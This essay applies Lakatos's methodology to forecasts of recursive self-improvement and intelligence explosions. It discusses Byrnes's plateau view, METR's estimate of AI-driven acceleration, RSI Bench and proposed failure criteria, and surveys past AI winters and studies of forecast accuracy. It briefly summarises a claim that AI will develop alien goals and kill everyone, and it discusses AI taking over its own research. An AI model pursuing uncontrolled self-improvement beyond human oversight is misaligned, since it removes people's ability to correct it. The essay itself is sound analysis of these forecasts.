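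*The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022) applies Lakatos's method to a related programme, which uses artificial neural networks as models of the brain. People can design adversarial inputs that fool these models but would not fool a human. Doerig and colleagues conclude that the networks lack some mechanism that people have, which shows researchers what to add. A follower of Popper might instead conclude that the networks are refuted as models of human vision. Doerig and colleagues judge the programme highly progressive, though they are judging their own field. By the same reasoning, a single thing that LLMs cannot do is at first only a hint about what to change.

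The forecasting programme has a different hard core, the loop claim that progress will accelerate once AI does most AI research. Claims about which route leads there, and when, form its protective belt. The loop claim alone implies nothing about 2026, just as Newton's laws alone do not determine where the planets will be tonight.

An engineering programme can degenerate without weakening the forecasting programme. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called symbolic AI, which relied on hand-written rules, a degenerating programme, but this didn't weaken Good's forecast because Good had expected AI to use neural networks. Similarly, if LLM developers spent the next five years explaining away missed targets while another group automated AI research using a different design it had named in advance, the LLM programme would be degenerating but the forecasting programme would not.

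The reverse could also happen. LLMs might keep gaining unexpected abilities and come to do nearly all AI research without progress speeding up. LLMs would then be a great engineering success, but forecasters of recursive self-improvement would be running a degenerating programme if they explained each failure to speed up only after it happened, blaming slow chips one year, slow experiments the next and regulation the year after.

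A forecasting programme can also degenerate without a single failed prediction. Lakatos thought this had happened to the work of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set out to show how facts support scientific theories and ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Carnap kept solving problems, but more and more of them came from his own earlier work. Research on intelligence explosions could degenerate in the same way if its models take most of their inputs from other models. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among experts mainly to a lack of strong evidence.

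### Three questions to ask about the reply

The reply that recursive self-improvement "will come from another paradigm" changes a supporting assumption and keeps the central claim. Whether this is fair depends on when people say it, what it rules out, and what it has correctly predicted.

Moving to another paradigm is easier to defend if the person raised the possibility before the shortfall, since nobody can have invented a hypothesis published in 2023 to explain a disappointment in 2028. An early statement may also record how likely the person thought LLMs were to be the route to recursive self-improvement, which is the probability used in Strevens's formula. A later hypothesis can still be a good one if it makes a prediction that others can test. Astronomers proposed Neptune only after Uranus had strayed from its expected orbit, but they also calculated where the new planet should be.

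A fair move to another paradigm should produce a claim that rules something out. "Another paradigm will manage it eventually" fits every possible future. A more specific claim, such as "A system modelled on the brain will do it by 2050, and LLMs never will", would be wrong if no such system did it by 2050 or if an LLM ever did. Lakatos did not demand that supporters of a research programme say what would make them abandon its hard core, and he suspected that some Newtonians would have found the question as baffling as some Marxists did. But he did require the protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses around the core to produce testable predictions, and a claim about the next paradigm belongs to that belt.

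One test of the claim that another paradigm will cause an intelligence explosion is whether its supporters have correctly predicted something that their rivals did not. Their rivals are LLM enthusiasts, who think LLMs will cause an explosion, and sceptics, who think nothing will. A shortfall in LLMs would count against the enthusiasts but not against the sceptics, who also expected it. To strengthen their case against the sceptics, supporters of another paradigm need results from that paradigm, such as a system of the kind they named doing original research by roughly the date they gave.

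### Byrnes's plateau and his correction

Byrnes is a useful test case because his views are on record from 2023 to 2026. So far, he has had to explain the success of LLMs rather than their failure.

Byrnes (2023), in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, called himself an "LLM plateau-ist", which he defined as someone who thinks that LLMs will plateau before they become transformative AI, meaning AI that would radically change the world. He argued that a plateau would not make transformative AI safe or necessarily distant, because 10 or 20 years is more than enough time for researchers to invent, refine and scale up techniques that do not yet exist.

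He therefore said, well before any shortfall, that another paradigm would do it. His predictions about what would not happen are less impressive. He said that LLMs would not become transformative AI, and that no AI would do so in 2023 and probably not in 2024, but about the next 10 or 20 years he wrote, "Maybe, maybe not. Nobody knows." He also declined to explain why he expected a plateau, partly because he feared that his ideas might speed up dangerous AI if they were right, so readers could not work out which tasks LLMs would fail at. He gained little from being right about 2023 and 2024, since hardly any of his rivals expected transformative AI so soon.

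In a correction added at the top of the essay in June 2026, Byrnes stood by everything except the word "plateau", which he had already withdrawn in his interview with Liron. This time he compared LLMs to a chess engine taking a test that is half chess puzzles and half sports trivia. The engine's score would level off at 50%, however good its chess became, because it would never learn the trivia.

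The correction can look like an excuse. Someone who read in 2023 that LLMs would plateau would naturally have expected their progress to slow. Byrnes encouraged this in a footnote, where he assumed that LLMs were so far ahead of other approaches that they would either "plateau soon" or win the race to transformative AI. By June 2026 they had done neither. The corrected view is compatible with LLMs improving indefinitely on many tests, and Byrnes adopted it after they had improved. Lakatos required each theory in a series to predict more than the one before, but the corrected view seems to predict less.

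The new wording can also look like a fair clarification. The essay defined the plateau relative to transformative AI, not as an end to all LLM improvement. Its main claim has not changed, and LLMs have not refuted it. In one respect the new wording is easier to refute, because a single LLM could disprove it by doing one of the supposedly impossible things, such as building the billion-dollar business he described to Liron.

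The second reading is closer to the truth, though the footnote shows that Byrnes did drop a real prediction. He also left the old text in place and blamed the word on his own "sloppy thinking". This meets Lakatos's standard, since he thought it honest to stick with a degenerating programme if the record stays public. Byrnes's correction doesn't count as a successful prediction, though, and his best chance of making one is probably his view that humans, not LLMs, will invent the next paradigm, because many LLM enthusiasts expect the opposite.

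A comment under the essay points to a way the plateau view could still become an excuse. "LLMs will never get there" might refer to larger versions of current models, any transformer trained to predict text, or any language model that uses a transformer. If a system that began as an LLM but learned mostly through reinforcement learning automates AI research in 2029, someone who holds the plateau view could either admit they were wrong or claim that the new paradigm had arrived. Byrnes now counts reinforcement learning as part of what "LLM" means, so he would have to admit he was wrong. Others who hold his view should say beforehand whether they would do the same.

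### Sixty years without an explosion

Some critics think the hard core itself is the problem. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the best-known charge of this kind in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the argument, since they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose work critics say will destroy the world. They are criticising the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, not RSI. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI trained by methods like today's will develop alien preferences and kill everyone. Barnett et al. call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent AI and no testable ones about earlier systems. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee LLMs and have always said afterwards that the new evidence fits their views, which is the same complaint Lakatos made about Marxists.

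One reader of Barnett and colleagues replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so its absence now proves little. This is logically sound, but it implies that the theory is hard to test now. The claim about a self-improvement loop is also hard to test now, because it concerns what happens after AI has taken over most AI research.

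El Louadi (2025) writes in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that, sixty years after Good's paper, there have been "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion. He argues that experiments in self-improvement produced modest gains that then levelled off, and that people devised every major advance in AI design from 2023 to 2025. He concludes that such a long absence requires a Bayesian update towards scepticism.

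The usual reply is that the condition for recursive self-improvement has never been met. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes this condition as AI that can carry out the entire process of AI development, from choosing research questions to testing the new systems. No such AI existed in those sixty years, so the claim that it would start a self-improvement loop was never tested, and the Bayes factor for that claim is about 1.

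The sixty years do count against timing claims. Suppose that in 1965 someone gave an intelligence explosion a 60% chance of beginning by 2000, a 30% chance of beginning later and a 10% chance of never happening. When 2000 ended without one, only the last two possibilities remained, so the probability of "never" rose from 10% to 25%. El Louadi is right that the absence of an explosion should change some probabilities, but most of the change concerns whether and when AI will be able to take over the research.

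El Louadi anticipates the reply about the triggering condition and argues that AI performance has improved smoothly as computing power grew more than a millionfold, with no sign of a threshold. But people did the research throughout that period, so the trend doesn't show what would happen if AI did it. His graph of the trend is weaker evidence still, because he calculated expected performance from the growth in computing power, using a formula that already assumes smooth improvement. The line would have been smooth whatever the models' measured results were. A second graph shows annual gains on MMLU, a widely used exam for AI models, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose. But the exam has a maximum score, so the gains had to shrink as models approached it.

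People can also misuse the reply about the triggering condition by making the condition stricter whenever AI gets close to meeting it. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported in its *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 that AI agents now write code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set priorities and judge results. The institute notes that "recursive self-improvement" often means full automation with no human intervention. If the loop claim applied only to full automation, it could remain untested for as long as one person still approved every experiment.

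The claim is easier to test if it concerns AI doing most of the research, because partial automation should then speed up progress somewhat. METR, which evaluates AI systems, looked for this speed-up at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful.

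Even if the estimate is right, it only weakly supports the loop claim. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says that some observers take AI's growing role in AI research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. Good tools could double the pace of research once, but only the loop claim gives a strong reason to expect the pace to keep rising as AI does more of the work.

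### What would now count as a failed prediction

Forecasters can avoid most of these arguments by stating early what evidence would change their minds. In January 2026, *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* listed events that would make its author expect a takeoff driven by software alone. The discussion below it adds that if current returns to research are too low, that should count against such a takeoff, because early improvements would be less likely to compound.

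Vague commitments are much less useful. *Underdetermination at the frontier* recounts that in October 2025 Sam Altman announced an internal OpenAI goal of having an automated "AI research intern" by September 2026. That month has passed, and people can still argue about whether an AI agent that runs experiments under supervision counts as an intern.

Better measures are becoming available. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 AI research tasks, each with a working baseline and a best possible score. GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest of the 13 models tested, closed an average of 29.7% of the gap between the two, and Yi and Gosai conclude that RSI has not arrived. No model averaged more than 6.2% on tasks in pre-training, when a model first learns from a huge body of data. These percentages may understate the models' ability, since the best possible score is sometimes zero error,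 which no researcher could reach either, so it would be fairer to compare the models with human experts.

As of December 2026, reasonable commitments might look like this:

| Claim | Result that would count as a failure | Excuse to rule out now |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs will automate AI research by the end of 2029 | Human experts still clearly outperform the best LLMs on tasks like those in RSI Bench | The system that succeeded was "really" an LLM, or the tasks never mattered |
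| Full RSI will arrive by the end of 2027 | People at the leading companies still set research priorities and judge results | Their role is only a formality |
| Progress accelerates once AI does most AI research | AI does most of the research for two years, computing power keeps growing, and the pace does not rise | "Most" meant "all" |

The date in the second row is close to one that forecasters take seriously. Mowshowitz wrote in November 2026 that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away, though he allowed that bottlenecks, mistaken estimates or a decision to stop could prevent it. If full RSI hasn't happened by the end of 2027, the timing claim will have failed, but the loop claim will be only slightly less credible.

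### Feyerabend's objection and stagnant programmes

The two years in the last row are a judgement, and Lakatos's theory cannot supply a better figure. Lakatos thought that new programmes might need decades before their predictions began to succeed, and that degenerating ones could recover. His critic Paul Feyerabend pointed out that this lets supporters wait indefinitely, asking "Why not wait a bit longer?" (quoted in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, Branahl 2024).

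Feyerabend presented this as a dilemma. Requiring scientists to abandon degenerating programmes will sometimes make them abandon one that was about to recover, but without that requirement, calling a programme degenerating makes no practical difference. Lakatos replied that his method was meant to appraise programmes, not to advise scientists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest them, and finds no developed answer to the dilemma in Lakatos's letters.

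With Lakatos's encouragement, Peter Urbach argued in 1974 that explaining differences between groups' IQ scores by their environments was a degenerating programme, compared with explaining them by heredity. In 1987 James Flynn reported that children and grandchildren scored much higher than their parents and grandparents had. Heredity could not explain this difference, and the programme Urbach had called degenerating took the lead.

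Branahl proposes a third category for programmes that are neither progressing nor degenerating. A programme is stagnant if it meets four criteria:

- Its own researchers regard the lack of empirical progress as a problem.
- No rival programme is doing better.
- The obstacle is an external limit, such as technology, money or human ability, and not a mistake in the programme.
- The subject is important enough for researchers to keep working on it.

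He is thinking mainly of fundamental physics, where some theories need experiments that nobody can afford to build. A stagnant programme deserves neither praise nor blame, because no evidence is arriving to judge it by.

"Stagnant" reasonably describes the loop claim for most of the sixty years that El Louadi counts, when no machine could do useful AI research. The label is becoming less reasonable now that AI does a large part of the work and METR can at least estimate the effect. The LLM paradigm would also be stagnant if LLMs stalled because developers could not get enough electricity or chips, but it would be degenerating if they stalled because the method could not produce original ideas, or if another kind of AI overtook them.

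Branahl gives no figure for how long a programme may go without success, and admits that "whatever one postulates, Feyerabend wins." Forecasters are in a better position than physicists because a timing claim contains its own deadline. The loop claim has no deadline, so its supporters need to set a period, like the two years above, before AI takes over the research.

### From a verdict to a probability

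Lakatos's verdicts are not probabilities, and he did not think scientists could calculate a theory's probability from the evidence. But he thought science aims at truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he urged Popper to accept a "whiff of 'inductivism'", a principle connecting success in testing with closeness to the truth, and that Lakatos needed the same principle himself. Without it, the loop claim could belong to a highly progressive programme and still be no more likely to be true.

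Bayes' rule already accounts for much of what Lakatos valued, provided people estimate the probabilities honestly. A novel prediction is one that is improbable under rival theories, so its success has a large Bayes factor. An explanation invented after an event usually gains no support from it, because its inventors would have found another explanation if the event had gone differently.

His method helps to check those numbers, especially over a series of revisions. Suppose a forecaster gives an explosion by 2040 a probability of 0.5 and thinks that, if it happens, there is a 60% chance it will come through one particular paradigm. When that paradigm fails, the forecaster moves to a second and gives it 60% of the remaining probability of an explosion, then does the same with a third when the second fails. If the third fails too, and each failure is evidence only about its own paradigm, each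 one multiplies the odds of an explosion by 0.4. The probability falls from 0.5 to 0.29, then to 0.14 and then to 0.06. Each move to a new paradigm may be reasonable, but a forecaster who is still at 0.5 after all three failures has been making excuses.

If people have made excuses, that is mainly a reason to trust them less. A reader who raised their estimate of an intelligence explosion because confident forecasters expected one should undo that increase if those forecasters explained away every failure. The failed predictions may justify lowering the estimate further, by the amounts that Bayes' rule gives. The excuses themselves would justify an additional reduction only if forecasters were more likely to make them when no explosion is coming, and they may not be, since people also defend true beliefs badly.

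## What past AI winters showed about forecasts

When an AI paradigm has failed, another has sometimes arrived to replace it, though people who respond to a failure by pointing to the next paradigm may still be making excuses. Researchers lost faith in perceptrons around 1970, in general-purpose symbolic AI a few years later, and in expert systems around 1990. Confidence fell and money became scarce in the mid-1970s and again after the late 1980s, periods that histories of the field call AI winters. Each time, people drew conclusions about the technique, AI as a whole and how long AI would take, and they were often right about one of these and wrong about another.

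### Perceptrons

In 1957 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt proposed the perceptron, a simple neural network that learns to classify images. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) quotes a report from that year in which Rosenblatt expected such machines to eventually form concepts, translate languages and solve problems by inductive logic. By 1959 he was calling the perceptron the first machine "capable of having original ideas", according to *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988).

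The simplest perceptron gives each point of an image a weight, adds up the weights of the lit points, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published proofs that single-layer perceptrons cannot practically do some very easy tasks, such as detecting whether the number of lit points is odd.

Two points are enough to show the difficulty. The machine adds the weights of the lit points and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold t. It should answer "yes" only when an odd number of points are lit. If the weights are a and b, the total is 0 when neither point is lit, and the answer should be "no", so t must be at least 0. When one point is lit the answer should be "yes", so a and b must each be greater than t. But then a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the machine wrongly answers "yes" when both points are lit.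 Training cannot help, since no suitable weights exist.

Adding a middle layer removes the problem. For example, a unit there that responds only when both points are lit can cancel the wrong "yes". Minsky and Papert considered machines with more layers, but their "intuitive judgment" was that the extension was sterile, and they invited others to confirm or reject this. Dreyfus and Dreyfus write that Minsky and Papert ignored Rosenblatt's own work on such machines in their mathematical chapters, and that Minsky and Papert's laboratory was competing with perceptron projects for money.

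Hardly anyone took up the invitation. By 1970 only a few poorly funded groups still worked on neural networks, and Rosenblatt had trouble publishing. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), the historian Thomas Haigh notes that a standard 1983 textbook dismissed networks in two sentences, on the grounds that no attempt had had any success.

Researchers concluded that neural networks were the wrong way to build AI, though few thought AI itself was impossible. Most of the field's money and confidence went to symbolic AI. Dismissing neural networks was a serious mistake. During the 1980s David Rumelhart, James McClelland and others had striking success with networks of several layers, and today's LLMs belong to the same family. Minsky and Papert's theorems are still true, but people had treated a limit of the narrowest paradigm, single-layer perceptrons, as a limit of neural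 networks in general.

Their pessimism was more accurate about the near future. Neural networks did not dominate AI until the 2010s, more than 40 years after the book.

### Symbolic AI and the Lighthill report

In the 1950s Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw wrote an early symbolic AI program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do".

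The main technical obstacle was the combinatorial explosion. A symbolic program usually solves a problem by searching through sequences of steps, and the number of sequences multiplies with each step. If each chess position allows about 30 moves, the next four moves can go about 810,000 ways, and the next eight about 656 billion. A computer a thousand times faster can look only about two moves further ahead in the same time. Success on small problems was therefore a poor guide to success on large ones, and faster computers helped less than people expected.

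Machine translation was the first area of AI to lose its government funding, after an American committee reported in 1966 that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was about to.

In 1972 the British Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside AI, for an independent view of the field. Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, divided the field into three parts. He found respectable though disappointing progress in two of them, practical automation and computer models of the nervous system. He judged that the third, the attempt to build robots and general problem-solvers, was failing. This third part was supposed to connect the other two and justify treating AI as a single field.

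Lighthill observed that programs worked well only when programmers had supplied a great deal of knowledge about a narrow subject. One of his examples was a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. The best chess programs played only at the level of an English county club, and most of their skill came from human knowledge of how to evaluate a position. The general-purpose program seemed to him "as remote as ever".

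His judgement on dates was very good. He reported a widespread view that general systems able to learn and handle a large body of knowledge were unrealistic in the twentieth century. He contrasted this with letters from respected scientists, some of whom thought all-purpose intelligence on a human scale was possible in the 1980s and machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. Those predictions were wrong, and LLMs, which are general systems that learn and hold a great deal of knowledge, did not appear until the twenty-first century.

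Lighthill's judgement on what AI could ever do was worse. He called handwriting recognition "completely out of reach" and thought the prospects for commercially valuable translation were poor. Neural networks now do both well. According to the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*, he also expected researchers to abandon the general part of AI within 25 years, with the other two parts joining engineering and biology. Something like this happened for a while, but researchers later returned to the general part.

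### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

Researchers designed expert systems around Lighthill's observation that programs succeed when people give them detailed knowledge of a narrow subject. They interviewed experts and wrote down what the experts knew as rules. Edward Feigenbaum, who led this work at Stanford, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a highly skilled professional. The best-known system, XCON, began with 480 rules for turning customers' orders into computer configurations. Its owner, the Digital Equipment Corporation, said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year.

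In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers that people could talk to in ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned Americans that Japan might overtake them in computing as it had in televisions, and the United States, Britain and the European Community started their own programmes. The American military's Strategic Computing Initiative, launched in 1983, was based on the assumption that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would work on a large scale once the hardware improved. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

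The rules were expensive to maintain. By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems, and other companies found that they had to hire new experts to automate the work of their existing ones. At the end of 1987 the military gave up its main project to build a self-driving land vehicle. The Fifth Generation project built parallel computers for logical reasoning, but few people used them, and the project ended in 1992. The most ambitious attempt to write down knowledge was Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in 1983. He expected that after about 2,000 person-years of work, the system could learn the rest by reading. Cyc has grown to 30 million rules but has not reached that point.

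Haigh calls the result a two-decade slump. By 2010, English-language books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as they had at the peak. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, between 1995 and 2010. Some researchers continued their work under labels such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition".

The collapse of the AI market in the late 1980s was weak evidence about human-level AI, because the boom had hardly been about it, though the general public might reasonably have concluded that AI did not work. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied old forecasts for the foundation Open Philanthropy, found that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercially useful systems for narrow tasks. Muehlhauser (2016) recounts that in 1984 Minsky and Roger Schank, another leading researcher, argued that these systems used programming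 techniques about twenty years old, which cheaper computers had made practical. They thought real advances in machine intelligence would require breakthroughs that had not yet happened. Anyone who agreed with them had no reason to lower their probability of human-level AI by 2050 when the market collapsed four or five years later.

Researchers also foresaw the collapse. The term "AI winter" comes from a 1984 conference panel, held near the height of the boom. There, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the military's vehicles and the Fifth Generation project failed and companies lost interest.

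### Dreyfus on symbolic AI and on machines

Nearly twenty years before that panel, Hubert Dreyfus made a deeper criticism in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He described a recurrent pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". He thought symbolic AI ran into these difficulties because it assumed all intelligent behaviour follows rules that someone could write down. In his view, people mostly rely on skill. They see what matters in a situation without first listing its features, and they understand a sentence because they know a great deal about its context.

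Dreyfus wrote only much later, in the 1988 article with his brother, that symbolic AI increasingly looked like "a perfect example of what Imre Lakatos has called a degenerating research program". The brothers described three stages of about ten years each. Researchers first looked for general methods of search, then built programs for tiny artificial worlds, and then tried to represent common sense.

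The second stage produced SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program of about 1970, which could hold an impressive conversation about coloured blocks on a table. Researchers hoped to make small worlds like this one gradually more realistic and combine them. But Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued that the worlds people live in, such as business or the theatre, make sense only against a background of common human concerns that a table of blocks lacks. Winograd later said that the conversation had been carefully scripted and that the program had never worked reliably.

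In the third stage, Minsky hoped that common sense could be captured by cataloguing a few hundred thousand facts. He and others proposed new ways of organising those facts, but none worked for everyday knowledge. This fits Lakatos's description fairly well, because researchers kept revising the programme without achieving the successes they had predicted. The programme later succeeded in narrow areas. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, it used search and human advice about how to evaluate positions, the same combination that Lighthill had found unimpressive. Simon was therefore right about the technique, but the win came thirty years later than he had forecast.

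Muehlhauser expected to find Dreyfus's 1965 report unconvincing, but concluded that it was largely correct for roughly the right reasons. He also found that AI researchers had barely responded to it and had often misrepresented it when they did. Dreyfus therefore deserves a good deal of credit for his assessment of the paradigm.

Dreyfus's conclusions about machines were less reliable. Muehlhauser notes that he often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant a computer running symbolic programs, which invited readers to conclude that no computer could do it. Some of his arguments did go beyond symbolic programs. In 1965 he argued that simulating the brain's physical processes was also hopeless, because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take too long. This would rule out copying the brain in detail, but not a network that learns without copying it.

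By 1988 Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus were sympathetic to neural networks and recognised that nobody had really refuted Rosenblatt's approach, but they thought networks might be "getting a deserved chance to fail". A network can generalise from its examples in many ways, and they argued that it might need the size and structure of a human brain to generalise as people do. To learn from its own experience, they thought, it would also require human needs, emotions and a humanlike body.

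LLMs have no body, yet they became good at context and everyday reasoning by training on text. If Dreyfus's broader argument is about what machines can do, this is strong evidence against it. In *What Can Computers Do Now?* (2024), Schuering and Schmid still thought that AI merely imitated abilities such as moral reasoning, and that Dreyfus's statements still held. But they admitted that these statements are very open-ended, and a claim about "genuine" understanding that no behaviour could contradict does not help predict what AI will do.

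Dreyfus was right about symbolic AI because he had identified a specific weakness in it. He had less evidence for his claims about machines in general, because those claims required knowing what every other technique would be like.

### Dated forecasts and what they relied on

If forecasts failed only because they relied on the wrong technique, then forecasters who named no technique should have done better. I. J. Good is the best test because he gave so many dates, and the four forecasts below all failed. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he expected the intelligence explosion around 1978. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more probable than not by 2000, and in 1970 he put it at about 1994, give or take ten years.

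Other forecasters relied on trends in hardware. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power of the human brain and calculated when computers would reach it. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected a $10 million supercomputer to do so before 2010. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He relied mainly on hardware growth but allowed for several routes to superhuman intelligence, including improvements to human brains.

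| Forecaster | Forecast | What it relied on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion within 10 years | Symbolic programs | Happened in 1997, thirty years late |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any human work within 20 years | Mainly symbolic programs | Failed |
| Minsky, 1967 | AI is substantially solved within a generation | Mainly symbolic programs | Failed |
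| Good, 1962 | An intelligence explosion around 1978 | No fixed technique | Failed |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, within ten years either way | No fixed technique | Failed |
| Moravec, 1988 | A supercomputer with the power of a human brain before 2010 | Hardware trend | Hardware arrived in time, without human-level AI |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Hardware trend, several routes | Right about 2005; 2030 still open |

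Forecasts of early dates were no more accurate when they didn't specify a technique. Good's forecasts depended on technique less visibly than Simon's, but they failed just as completely, because a machine has to use some technique and none available before 2000 was good enough.

Hardware forecasts fared somewhat better, partly because they set later dates and partly because computing power grew predictably. But Moravec's hardware forecast was not enough to predict when AI would arrive, because supercomputers passed his estimate of the brain's computing power while people still did not know what software would produce AI.

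In 1985, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff gave rough dates for a series of AI milestones and argued that once machines matched the whole community of computer scientists, their ability would grow towards an "infinity point". The dates were timing claims, but the argument about growth was a version of the loop claim. None of the winters tested that argument, because no machine had come close to doing the work of all computer scientists.

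### Studies of forecasting accuracy

A few famous quotations can support almost any conclusion about AI forecasts, so several researchers have tried to study the forecasts systematically. For the largest early collection, two researchers gathered 257 predictions from the literature since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) found in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* that 95 of these gave a usable date for human-level AI, and they reduced each of the 95 to a single year.

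The predictions often differed by fifty years. Dates between 16 and 25 years away were especially common, making up 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert". The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts. They found little support for the joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

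The finding that expert and non-expert predictions did not differ came from a spreadsheet mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that the column Armstrong and Sotala used to identify experts recorded whether a prediction appealed to expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Good, Moravec and three others appeared in both groups, so some experts were compared with themselves. After Armstrong regrouped the data, 54% of predictions by researchers working specifically on human-level AI placed it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The groups did differ, but there were too few predictions to tell which was more accurate.

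AI Impacts, the research group where Katja Grace works, also removed duplicates and doubtful entries from the collection, which left 65 predictions. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* shows that people writing before and after 2000 expected AI to be similarly far in the future. But all six predictions from before 1980 were shorter than the overall median of 30 years. The probability of that happening by chance is about 1.6%, the same as six coin tosses all landing heads.

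These six forecasters do not seem to have been typical of their time. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that, so most did not share Simon's optimism even before the Lighthill report. The median answer was 50 years, longer than in most modern surveys, though Michie offered no choices between 20 and 50. People who volunteer predictions in public tend to be more optimistic than survey respondents, by roughly a decade in AI Impacts' comparisons.

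The resemblance between current AI forecasts and those that failed is weaker evidence against the current ones than people often assume. Suppose that in 1990 equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20, 30 and 40 years. By 2015 only the predictions of 10 and 20 years would have failed, so the failed predictions would be much more optimistic than the whole group. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains that if a whole collection of predictions resembles its own failures, the newer predictions in it must differ from the older ones.

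A rational forecaster could keep predicting that AI is 20 years away. If AI had a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, the median forecast would stay at 20 years until it arrived. An unchanging 20-year forecast therefore doesn't prove that forecasters are learning nothing, as some argue. I. J. Good did learn something. He expected AI in 16 years when he wrote in 1962 and in 24 years when he wrote in 1970, so over eight years his expected date became 16 years later.

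Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. In 2019 Open Philanthropy paid for a tournament of 111 questions on Metaculus, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that participants had underestimated progress on tests of AI ability and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of published forecasts, found that most predictions about 2025 had overestimated AI's progress. The tournament's organisers chose the questions in advance, whereas the review collected predictions that people had chosen to make, and it acknowledges that optimists are more likely to make them.

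### How much two or three winters can prove

The number of AI winters is uncertain. Haigh argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that the winter of the 1970s never happened. The AI group of the ACM, the main professional society for computing, grew from 1,241 members when the Lighthill report came out in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Funding cuts fell mainly on a few famous laboratories, whose members later wrote the histories. Membership is an imperfect measure, because people can join a society while funding and confidence are falling, but this growth is hard to reconcile with a general collapse.

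If we count perceptrons, symbolic AI and expert systems as three leading paradigms that failed to produce human-level AI, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next paradigm a one in five chance of success. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which makes one success in five cases. Expert systems were a kind of symbolic AI, however, and if we count the two together, the chance becomes one in four. Both estimates depend mostly on the imaginary cases. The rule also ignores everything we know about the next paradigm, including that LLMs can already do many things that none of the three earlier paradigms could.

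Hindsight affects which failures people remember and how they describe them. The rejection of neural networks looks foolish because they came back. Symbolic AI has not come back as a route to general intelligence, so anyone who declared it a dead end in 1973 now looks wise. A rule such as "failed paradigms return" would be based only on neural networks.

The quotations are not always reliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, and the article also called Alan Turing "Ronald". Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate Simon's 1960 forecast too, because Simon expected humans to keep an economic advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment. This is only a partial defence, because a machine that can do a job may still cost more than a person. Haigh quotes Simon writing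 in the same year that machines able to perform "any and all human functions in organizations" were much less than 25 years away.

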